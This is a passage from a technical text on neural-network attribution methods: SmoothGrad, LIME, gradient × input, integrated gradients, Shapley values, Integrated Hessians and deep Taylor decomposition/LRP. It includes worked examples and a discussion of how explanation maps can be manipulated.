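Gradients can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs (*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, 2023), and the resulting maps look like scattered noise. Two popular methods summarise the network's behaviour near the input instead of using the tangent at that single point. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. LIME also samples points near the input, but it uses only the network's outputs there. It fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to points closer to the input, and takes the model's slopes as the scores.

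The tangent to ReLU(x) at x = 1 has a slope of 1. If SmoothGrad adds uniform noise between −2 and 2, the samples lie between −1 and 3. A quarter of them have a gradient of 0 and the rest have a gradient of 1, so SmoothGrad, which averages these gradients, gives 0.75. An ordinary least-squares line through the same samples has a slope of 0.84. If the noise is Gaussian, the average gradient equals the slope of the least-squares line for any well-behaved function, by Stein's lemma. With a standard deviation of 2, both are 0.69 here. SmoothGrad gives the derivative of a blurred version of the network rather than the network's own derivative at x = 1, and wider noise blurs it more.

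Both methods rely on random samples, so their scores vary from run to run. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, on synthetic data and on data from fields such as online shopping and finance. Both needed far fewer samples to stabilise than the paper's theory predicted. SmoothGrad stabilised faster, as one would expect for a ReLU network, because within one linear region it needs only one sample, whereas an ordinary least-squares fit with d slopes and a constant needs at least d + 1 points. Both methods also stabilised faster with less noise, though stable scores can still describe the wrong neighbourhood.

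*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients, approximate the network locally with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the measure of error they minimise. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method is best in every neighbourhood. In the ReLU example, the tangent at x = 1 fits perfectly between 0 and 2, but the line with a slope of 0.84 fits better between −1 and 3.

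Disagreement between methods therefore needn't mean that one of them is wrong. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper on function approximation recommends choosing the method most faithful to the network. This advice is useful once someone has decided which neighbourhood matters, which the theorem doesn't determine.

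### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that gradient × input can change when nothing important about the network does. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel the shift. If a neuron has weights u and bias b₁, and the shift is m, the new bias is

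b₂ = b₁ − u · m.

Every neuron then produces the same value as before. The two networks make the same predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent, and have the same gradients, but their gradient × input maps differ. The black background has a value of 0 in the original encoding, so it always scores zero. In the shifted encoding, the white strokes have a value of 0, so they score zero and only the other pixels can have a nonzero score.

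They also chose a shift to produce a map of their own design. To give an input x the scores s, they set each entry of the shift to

mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ,

so that multiplying the shifted input by the gradient gives exactly s. Using a hand-drawn cat as s, and limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible, they obtained maps that explained a digit with a picture of a cat. The cat appeared for gradient × input, for one form of LRP and for integrated gradients with either a zero or a black reference. SmoothGrad doesn't help, because it averages the scores of whatever method it uses. A method called PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it takes its reference from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift leaves unchanged.

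Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should give the same scores for both networks. The change in scores can also be interpreted as the result of a change in the reference picture. After the shift, an all-zero input represents a different picture, which in the cat experiment contains a faint negative of the cat. The new scores are first-order terms for an unintended comparison with that picture. Moving the reference point with the data solves the problem, because x − r then stays the same. Under the uniform shift of −1, a black reference moves with the data, so integrated gradients gave identical maps. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data would also undo many shifts, but not every transformation. The experiment is still a strong objection to gradient × input as people usually apply it, because its reference point depends on an arbitrary choice of pixel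 encoding.

### Manipulating the map

The shift experiment required a change to the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and changed the image by an amount that is hard to see. Starting from an image x, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

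h is the explanation map, h_target is the target map, g is the network's output and γ is the weight on keeping that output unchanged. The search needs second derivatives, so it used softplus in place of each ReLU. The result was then tested on the original network.

An attacker can alter an image so that its explanation map matches that of a different image, while the classifier's output barely changes. This attack was tested on 100 images with each of six explanation methods, using the image classifier VGG-16. In one example, an altered picture of a dog produced the map of a picture of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. The attack worked on the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP, and also on three other network architectures.

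Gradient × input can give opposite explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output. For example, a ReLU network without biases can compute the larger of two inputs, max(a, b), as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). At (5.001, 5) the gradient is (1, 0), so gradient × input attributes the whole output of 5.001 to a. At (5, 5.001) the gradient is (0, 1), so it attributes the whole output to b. In both cases the scores add up to the output, so conservation holds.

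Dombrowski and colleagues explain this through curvature. The inputs that share one output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a small step along the surface turns the gradient a long way, the surface must be sharply curved. For a network with softplus functions, they proved that the change in the direction of the gradient between two points p and q on the surface is at most

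β · C · d(p, q),

where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. The number β controls how closely softplus imitates the ReLU, whose sharp corner corresponds to an infinite β. A ReLU network therefore has no such bound.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the ReLU network for predictions but compute the explanation on a copy that uses softplus functions with a β of about 1. This recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. It also made new attacks much less successful, even when they targeted the smoothed explanation directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it usually needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, while the softplus method needs one forward and one backward pass. For a single-layer network, the softplus gradient provably equals SmoothGrad's average for a particular kind of noise. For deeper networks, the only evidence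 is that the maps look similar.

In the max(a, b) example, softplus with β = 1 changes both gradients to roughly (0.5, 0.5), so the explanation no longer reverses. But it also changes the network's output from 5.001 to 5.69, so the explanation is more stable partly because it describes a different function. The unsmoothed map of a manipulated image is still a correct gradient, but the attack shows that a correct gradient can fail to describe the network outside a tiny neighbourhood.

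Smoothing doesn't help if someone manipulates the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that retraining can change a network's explanations arbitrarily. This is possible because real data occupy only a small part of the input space, and the outputs there don't determine the derivatives in directions that leave it. Suppose inputs a and b are equal in every example. The models 2a and 102a − 100b then make identical predictions, but at (3, 3) gradient × input gives scores of 6 and 0 for the first model and 306 and −300 for the second. Smoothing the gradients would not change these scores, because both models are linear.

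*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that one can infer nothing tangible about a function from an explanation at a single point without knowing that the function is simple or that its explanations are stable nearby. The paper therefore casts doubt on whether current methods are suitable for compliance with the European Union's AI Act. This limitation matters most when an auditor sees only the explanation, since someone with access to the network can at least recompute the scores at neighbouring inputs and check whether they change.

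### Gradient scores on language models

A language model represents each token as a vector, its embedding. Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the embedding by its derivative and sums the products into one score per token. Its reference point is a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word. Researchers have also used gradients inside language models, for example to guide a search for where a model stores a fact. However, the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) cautions that such scores can't directly provide causal explanations.

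Text generation adds an ambiguity that image classifiers don't have. The model reads the tokens it has already generated before producing the next one, so those tokens are both outputs and inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". When every token could receive a score, the scores for "noir" concentrated on the French words before it. When the French words stayed fixed and only the prompt could receive scores, the scores concentrated on "black".

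Nguyen measured this effect on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, using integrated gradients rather than a single gradient. On average, the model's own generated tokens received 29 per cent of the total attribution and the question 25 per cent. Someone investigating a false answer could wrongly conclude from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. The percentages come from one model and answers of at most 16 tokens, so they may not hold elsewhere. But gradient × input has the same ambiguity, because it also requires choosing which tokens can receive scores.

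The same experiments showed a problem with conservation. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. As the input changes, the model can switch abruptly from one subnetwork to another, and the gradient doesn't include the resulting jump in the output. For example, suppose a model computes 2x when x is below 1 and 2x + 5 when it is above. The output at x = 3 is 11, but the gradient is 2 on both sides of the switch, so gradient × input and integrated gradients both give 6, which leaves out the jump of 5. Nguyen found that the scores often fell far short of conservation when the model could switch subnetworks between the reference and the input. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the error substantially, but the scores then leave out any effect that the input has through that choice.

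## Higher-order terms and the division of interactions

Gradient × input uses only first derivatives. Keeping higher-order Taylor terms can reduce the remainder, but some of these terms contain several inputs. Researchers must either divide each such term among its inputs or report it as a separate score for the group.

Adding higher-order terms can make a Taylor approximation less accurate. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the first-order expansion at 0 predicts a rise of 5 between x = 0 and x = 1. The second-order expansion predicts 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, which is further from the actual rise of 0.993 and has the wrong sign. The estimates converge on 0.993, but it takes many more terms to get close.

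### Independent and interaction effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the network at the reference point r and sort the terms by the inputs they contain. The terms that contain only input i add up to its independent effect, ψ(i). The terms that contain exactly the inputs in a set S add up to the interaction effect of that set, J(S). The output is then

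f(x) = f(r) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S),

where S runs over every set of two or more inputs.

Their example is a classifier that scores a picture as a study room using the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. Each input is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. When all three are present, the book has an independent effect of 3 and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2. Removing any object eliminates the interaction effect, because every term in J(S) contains a factor (xᵢ − rᵢ) for each input in S.

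Deng and colleagues also proved that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a measure from cooperative game theory that needs no derivatives:

J(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T).

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set, and x_T is the input with everything outside T reset to its reference value. For the function ab, with reference (2, 2) and input (3, 5), the output is 4 at the reference, 6 with only a changed, 10 with only b changed and 15 with both changed. The independent effects are 6 − 4 = 2 for a and 10 − 4 = 6 for b, and the interaction effect is 15 − 6 − 10 + 4 = 3.

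This result makes the effects useful even where the Taylor series fails. For example, the series for a sigmoid neuron around z = 0 diverges when |z| > π, but the dividends still exist and add up to the output. The main obstacle is the number of dividends. A 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and the number of larger sets grows exponentially.

### Four ways to divide a term

Deng and colleagues showed that fourteen attribution methods all compute a weighted sum of these effects,

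score of input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ_S · J(S),

and that the methods differ in their weights. The table compares four of them. Consider a single Taylor term that contains m inputs, with input i raised to the power κᵢ and all the powers adding up to k. In the term a²b, for example, κ is 2 for a and 1 for b, k is 3 and m is 2.

| Method | Share of the term for input i | Scores for ab, from (2, 2) to (3, 5) | Scores for a²b, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
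|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input × difference from the reference | κᵢ | 5 and 9 | 2 and 1 |
| Occlusion of one input at a time | 1 | 5 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | κᵢ / k | 3.5 and 7.5 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Shapley values | 1 / m | 3.5 and 7.5 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| *Actual change in output* | | *11* | *1* |

**Gradient × input** is the first method with a reference of zero. Deng and colleagues describe it as keeping one first-order term per input and ignoring the rest. This is correct for an expansion at the input, where the method takes its derivatives, but in the expansion at the reference, the method includes every term and gives most of them the wrong weight. Differentiating (xᵢ − rᵢ)^κᵢ and multiplying by (xᵢ − rᵢ) returns the same power multiplied by κᵢ. The shares of a term add up to its degree k instead of 1, so the scores for a²b total three times the output.

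**Occlusion** removes an interaction effect whenever it resets any of the inputs involved, so each of their scores includes the whole effect. In the study-room example, removing the book lowers the output by 5, and removing either the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. The scores total 9, although the output is 5.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that occlusion leaves interactions out. The conclusions differ because the 2021 paper expands at the input, (3, 5) in the ab example, rather than at the reference. Occluding a changes only a, so no term in the expansion at the input involves a change in b, and the whole fall of 5 counts as a's independent effect. In the expansion at the reference, the same fall consists of an independent effect of 2 and an interaction effect of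 3. Whether an effect counts as independent or as an interaction therefore depends on both the network and the expansion point.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, as Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou did for wage gaps:

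score of input i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + t(x − r)) dt.

For ab, the line from (2, 2) to (3, 5) is (2 + t, 2 + 3t). The derivative with respect to a is b, which averages 3.5 along the line, and a changes by 1, so its score is 3.5. The derivative with respect to b is a, which averages 2.5, and b changes by 3, so its score is 7.5. These scores exceed the independent effects of 2 and 6 by 1.5 each, so each input receives half of the interaction effect of 3.

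At a fraction t of the way along the line, every difference from the reference is t times its final value. The derivative of a term with respect to input i, multiplied by the full difference in that input, is therefore κᵢ · tᵏ⁻¹ times the term's final value. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the share in the table, κᵢ/k. These shares add up to 1, so the method conserves the total.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points, each of which requires a backward pass. For a²b from (0, 0) to (1, 1), averaging the gradients at t = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 gives scores of 0.77 and 0.385, which add up to 15.5 per cent more than the output. Moving each point to the middle of its interval takes the same amount of computation and gives 0.665 and 0.3325, which are almost exact.

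Dividing terms by their powers makes the scores depend on how the inputs are expressed, even when the quantity being explained is the same. For example, a box with a square base of side a and height b has volume a²b. Integrated gradients attributes two thirds of this volume to the base and one third to the height. If the dataset records the area of the base, A, instead of its side, the volume is Ab and each input receives half.

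### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To explain a network, one starts from the reference and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over every possible order. For the product ab, switching a first raises the output by 2, and switching it after b raises the output by 5, so a's Shapley value is 3.5. For b, the two changes are 6 and 9, which average 7.5.

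An interaction effect appears when the last of its inputs is switched. Each input is equally likely to be last, so each receives an equal share on average, which is the 1/m in the table. For the study room, the book scores 3 + 2/3 and the desk and the lamp score 2/3 each, for a total of 5.

Each order of switching gives a path from the reference to the input. For ab, changing a and then b gives scores of 2 and 9, and changing b and then a gives 5 and 6. Shapley values average these two paths, whereas integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them. The two methods agree on ab but not on a²b, because Shapley values use only inputs that are fully switched on or off. For a²b, the output is zero until both inputs are on, so Shapley values give a and b equal scores. Integrated gradients gives a the higher score because the output is more sensitive to a along the diagonal.

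Shapley values are the only scores with four properties: they add up to the change in output, an input that never affects the output scores zero, interchangeable inputs score equally, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. These properties justify dividing interactions equally only if one accepts that intermediate values of the inputs are irrelevant. An exact calculation also requires the output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, so Deng and colleagues (2021) recommend Shapley values only when there are few inputs.

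That paper also suggests how to choose between equal and unequal division. For the function x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃² at (10, 2, 1), with a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives scores of 1,593.3 and 566.7 to the first two inputs, while Shapley values give each of them 1,086.7. The paper argues that integrated gradients suits inputs that are investments, because the larger investor deserves a larger return, and that Shapley values are better for neighbouring pixels, because a brighter pixel shouldn't receive more credit. But integrated gradients divides each term according to the powers of the inputs, not their sizes, so x₁ receives three quarters of the value of x₁³x₂ even when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 10.

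Another choice is how to define an absent input. The calculations above use a single reference, but Sarpong and Commey describe two alternatives that use data. The marginal version replaces absent inputs with values drawn from a reference distribution, such as the training data. The conditional version averages the output over the data that match the present inputs. The two versions agree only when the inputs are statistically independent.

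For example, suppose a model computes 2a, and that a and b are always equal in the data and are 0 or 1 equally often. At (1, 1), the output is 2, and the average output over the data is 1. The marginal version attributes the difference of 1 entirely to a. In the conditional version, knowing that b = 1 reveals that a = 1, so each input scores 0.5. The conditional version avoids unrealistic combinations such as a = 0 and b = 1, but it can attribute part of the difference to an input that the model ignores.

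### Principles for dividing the terms

The 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues proposes three principles for a good attribution method:

- **Low approximation error.** The scores should cover almost all of the network's Taylor terms and leave a negligible remainder.
- **No allocation to unrelated inputs.** An independent effect should go only to its own input, and an interaction effect only to the inputs in its set.
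- **Complete allocation.** The shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three principles. Gradient × input fails the first, and occlusion fails the third. Occluding whole patches of an image also fails the second, because every pixel is credited with the effects of the others in its patch. The principles don't determine how to divide an interaction, since a²b can be split equally or with 2/3 going to a and 1/3 to b without violating them.

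The verdicts have also changed between papers. In 2020 and 2021, the last principle required an unbiased reference, one from which all the inputs differ by similar amounts. Integrated gradients failed because a black reference favours white pixels. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many references, passed. The 2023 paper dropped this requirement, and integrated gradients then satisfied every principle. Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using the gradients of a late layer, satisfied all three principles in 2021 but failed the first in 2023.

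Another weakness is that, for five of the fourteen methods, including DeepLIFT, which pass scores backwards through a network, the proofs describe one layer at a time and don't determine how the method divides the interactions of the whole network. For b ≥ 0, ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − b) compute the same function. At a = 3 and b = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's standard rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The function's effects are the same in both cases, so no fixed way of dividing them could produce both sets of scores. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

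### Tests on MNIST and ImageNet

In 2020, Deng and colleagues checked their formulas on 3,000 MNIST images. They computed each method's scores in the usual way and again from the first- and second-order Taylor terms, then measured the average difference as a percentage of the usual scores. For a three-layer, fully connected network with sigmoid neurons, the difference was at most 3.5 per cent. For a convolutional network, it was zero for gradient × input, because that method's scores are first-order terms. For the other methods, it ranged from 13 per cent (occlusion of single pixels) to 40 per cent (integrated gradients). They attributed the differences to the missing higher-order terms, because the second-order remainder averaged 42 per cent of the change in output for the convolutional network and only 8 per cent for the fully connected one.

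The 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues reports differences of at most 2.7 per cent, but only for polynomials and a fully connected sigmoid network. Its reference points were also copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise is small, this is an easier test than a comparison with a black image, because a short expansion is most accurate close to the point it is expanded around. The formulas already have proofs, so both experiments measure how much the higher-order terms matter.

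Both papers then tested whether methods that satisfy more principles also perform better. One test, on MNIST, measured infidelity, the average squared error in using the scores to predict how the output changes after square patches are removed. The methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity.

The other test used photographs from ImageNet in which a box around the object covered less than a third of the image. For a box of m pixels, the researchers selected the m highest-scoring pixels and measured the fraction inside the box. Random scores would average less than 0.33. In the 2023 results for the networks VGG-16 and VGG-19, the methods that satisfied all three principles were only slightly better on average.

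These results modestly support the principles. Counting how many principles each method satisfies gives very different failures equal weight, and the methods differ in other ways that could explain the results. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may use the background to recognise an object, in which case an accurate explanation would do badly on the box test.

*TaylorPODA* (2025) builds on this framework with its own rules for allocating Taylor terms, and it lets the shares of the interactions vary so that the scores suit a particular goal. For ab, a could receive anything from 2 to 5, with b receiving the rest of the 11. Adjustable shares are useful when the goal is clear, but if someone adjusts them to do well on a test, a good result on that test is no longer independent evidence that the scores are right.

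### Reporting interactions separately

Dividing an interaction among its inputs can hide it. The function a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is on and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input a score of zero, because its half of the interaction effect of −2 cancels its independent effect of 1. Yet switching off either input would raise the output from 0 to 1.

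One remedy is to give pairs of inputs their own scores. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) proposed in *Explaining Explanations*, applies integrated gradients twice. It first computes the score of input i, then attributes that score to every input j. For two different inputs, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(r + st(x − r)) ds dt.

Each input also has a score with itself, and all the scores add up to the change in output. For a + b − 2ab at (1, 1), each input's score with itself is 0.5, and the pair's score is −0.5 in each direction. The total is zero, but the negative scores show the conflict between the inputs. The pair receives only half of the interaction effect, because applying integrated gradients twice assigns the other half to the individual inputs.

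The second-order Shapley–Taylor index, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* by Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal (2020), assigns each input its independent effect and each pair its whole interaction effect. It divides the effect of a larger set equally among the pairs in that set. This resembles a Taylor expansion whose last term includes the remainder. For a + b − 2ab, the scores are 1 for each input and −2 for the pair. In the study-room example, the book scores 3, and the pairs book–desk, book–lamp and desk–lamp score 2/3 each. The total is correct, but the scores don't show that all three objects have to be present together.

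Both methods produce many more numbers than a saliency map. Scores for all 306,936 pixel pairs in a small digit image would be difficult to compute and to read, so pair scores are more practical for tables with few columns or for short sentences.

### ReLU networks and the softplus substitution

Derivatives don't reveal interactions in a ReLU network, because its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is 0, so the whole output is an interaction effect. But a second-order expansion at (0, 0) predicts no change, and Integrated Hessians gives the pair a score of zero.

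Methods that use only outputs or first derivatives don't have this problem. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the pair a score of 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both split the output equally, giving 0.5 to each input. Integrated gradients captures the interaction because the gradient changes halfway along the line from the reference, where the line crosses a region boundary.

For methods that do need second derivatives, the usual solution is to replace each ReLU with softplus,

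(1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)),

where a larger β gives a sharper bend. The substitution involves a trade-off, which the table shows for the same network.

| Function in place of the ReLU | Actual interaction effect | Second-order estimate at the reference |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.86 | 0.0005 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

With β = 1, the expansion is fairly accurate, but it describes a network with about a quarter of the original interaction. Raising β to 10 brings the network closer to the original, but almost all of its curvature is then near the bend, where an expansion at the reference can't capture it.

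Experiments by Deng and colleagues in 2020 suggest that second-order terms help less in such networks. The experiments compared explanations with and without these terms on two convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Adding the terms reduced infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 for the network with sigmoid neurons, but only from 0.84 to 0.75 for the one with softplus neurons.

Integrated Hessians works better than a single expansion when the softplus is sharp, because it integrates curvature along the whole line. As β grows, its score for the pair in the example approaches 0.17 in each direction instead of zero. However, the curvature lies in a band whose width is proportional to 1/β, so a sharper softplus requires more integration points.

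## Deep Taylor decomposition: one expansion per neuron

The methods described so far treat the network as a single function. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each neuron separately and passes the results from the output back to the inputs. Montavon and colleagues published it as a preprint in 2015 and as a journal article in 2017. They wanted to distribute the whole prediction over the pixels, and to give a mathematical basis to the largely heuristic rules of an existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

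### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP assigns each neuron an attribution score called its relevance, starting with the output neuron, whose relevance is the output itself. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and a neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them, until the relevance reaches the pixels. If every neuron passes on as much relevance as it received, the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores add up to the output.

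The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's weighted sum. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

For example, suppose the output neuron is max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the input is (3, 1). The output is 2 and the contributions are 3 and −1, so the scores are also 3 and −1.

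This rule is unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. At (2, 1.99) the weighted sum is only 0.01, so a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes 200 to x₁ and −199 to x₂. The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε. With ε = 0.1, the scores shrink to 18.2 and −18.1, but they sum to only 0.09, so most of the neuron's relevance is lost.

The αβ-rule keeps the total intact by dividing the positive and negative contributions separately:

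Rᵢ←ⱼ = [ α · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ] · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

The superscript + sets negative values to zero, and − sets positive values to zero. (Bach and colleagues gave β the opposite sign, so their condition is α + β = 1.) At (3, 1), setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives scores of 4 and −2, while α = 1 and β = 0 gives 2 and 0. Both pairs of scores add up to 2, as do the basic rule's 3 and −1.

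Bach and colleagues recognised that conservation leaves this choice open, and they described LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. They regarded a layer-by-layer Taylor expansion as an approximate form of LRP. They thought LRP was more general because it needs no second input for comparison and works even for neurons without derivatives. Montavon and colleagues instead derived the LRP rules from Taylor expansions.

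### Why not expand the whole network once?

Suppose f(x) is zero when an image x doesn't contain a certain object and positive when it does. Explaining a positive output with a single Taylor expansion requires a root point r, where f(r) = 0. Ideally, r would be the same image without the object. If the object is a building, r might be a copy of x with only the building blurred. Then x − r is zero everywhere else, so the surrounding trees and sky get a relevance score of zero.

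Montavon and colleagues make this precise by looking for the nearest root, the point that minimises ‖r − x‖² subject to f(r) = 0. For a smooth function that crosses zero at r with a nonzero gradient, the shortest line from x to the set of roots meets that set at a right angle. The difference x − r is then a positive multiple λ of the gradient at r, so each first-order term is

λ · [ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r) ]²,

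which is never negative.

Finding the nearest root requires an iterative search that evaluates the network many times and may return a root that isn't the nearest. Even when the search succeeds, the nearest root in a large network often looks identical to the original image, so the difference between them shows no recognisable object. The remainder can also be large, so the scores may not add up to the output.

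In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues add that an image has many reachable roots, few of which resemble real images, and that the gradients of deep networks are often noisy. A ReLU network without biases has one easily found root, the all-zero image. Approaching it along the line from x gives the gradient × input scores, which sum to the network's output. However, this root is usually far from x, and they attribute spurious negative scores to that distance.

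### Deriving the method

The derivation is simplest for a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons and output are

hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ) and f = Σⱼ hⱼ.

Montavon and colleagues require every bias bⱼ to be zero or negative. This guarantees that every neuron has a root, because its output is zero when all its inputs are zero. A neuron such as max(0, x + 1), whose bias is positive, has no root if x can't be negative.

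The method has four steps:

1. Set the relevance of the output to f(x).
2. Expand the output as a function of the hidden neurons. Since none of them can be negative, their sum is zero only when they are all zero, so this is the only possible root. Every derivative is 1, which makes the relevance of neuron j equal to its value: Rⱼ = hⱼ.
3. Expand each Rⱼ as a function of the inputs, at a root r⁽ʲ⁾ chosen for that neuron. Input i receives wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ − rᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) from neuron j.
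4. Add up what each input receives from all the neurons.

In a deeper network, steps 3 and 4 repeat for each layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

To find a root in step 3, one starts at x and moves against some direction v until the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias falls to zero. This happens at

rᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = xᵢ − vᵢ · Rⱼ / (Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ).

Substituting this root into the first-order term gives the general rule

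Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The fractions add up to 1 for any direction that reaches a root, so the rule always conserves the neuron's relevance. There is no remainder, because the neuron is linear all the way from x to the point where it switches off. (A ReLU has no derivative exactly at that point, so the method uses the slope on the active side.)

### Four rules and their roots

The choice of direction depends on which inputs are possible. The table shows four choices applied to the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), where the output is 1. The bounded rule also needs a minimum mᵢ and a maximum Mᵢ for each input, here 0 and 2.

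| Rule | Possible inputs | Direction vᵢ | Root | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | any numbers | wᵢⱼ | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| z, the basic LRP rule | any numbers | xᵢ | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 |
| z⁺ | zero or positive | xᵢ if wᵢⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 |
| zᴮ, the bounded rule | between mᵢ and Mᵢ | xᵢ − mᵢ if wᵢⱼ > 0, xᵢ − Mᵢ if wᵢⱼ < 0 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.67 and 0.33 |

All four pairs of scores add up to 1. This neuron's roots on the edge of its active region are the points (t, t), and expanding at (t, t) gives scores of 2 − t and t − 1. These also add up to 1, but the individual scores depend on the choice of root, even for a single neuron.

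**The w² rule** uses the nearest root. It divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the input values, so a black pixel can receive as much relevance as a white one. The explanation still varies between images because each neuron's relevance varies.

**The z⁺ rule** suits the inner layers of a ReLU network, where activations can't be negative. It lowers only the inputs with positive weights. If these all reach zero, neither the remaining contributions nor the bias can be positive, so there must be a root along the way. Inputs with negative weights don't change, so they receive no relevance. In the example, x₂ scores zero, although it reduces the neuron's output from 2 to 1. The rule is the same as the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, but Montavon and colleagues derived it rather than choosing it by trial and error.

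**The bounded rule** suits pixels. It moves each pixel with a positive weight towards its minimum and each pixel with a negative weight towards its maximum. Here x₂ receives a positive score because its value is 1, and a value of 2 would have suppressed the neuron more strongly. The scores also depend on the permitted range. If the maximum were 5 instead of 2, x₁ would score 0.33 and x₂ would score 0.67, so x₂ would appear more important even though the neuron and the input had not changed.

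A second neuron shows how the scores combine. Consider the network

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

at (2, 1). The two neurons have values, and therefore relevances, of 1 and 2. Under the z⁺ rule, the first neuron passes 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The second divides its relevance in the ratio 2 : 1, passing 1.33 to x₁ and 0.67 to x₂. The totals are 2.33 and 0.67, which add up to the output of 3.

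The gradient of this network at (2, 1) is (2, 0), so gradient × input gives scores of 4 and 0. Their sum exceeds the output by 1 because of the second neuron's bias of −1. The z⁺ rule accounts for the bias by using a root away from the origin. But it also gives x₂ a positive score, even though a small change in x₂ has no effect on the output, because it includes x₂'s positive weight in the second neuron and leaves out its negative weight in the first. The two neurons have different roots, (1, 1) and (0.67, 0.33), so the final scores are not relative to any single reference point.

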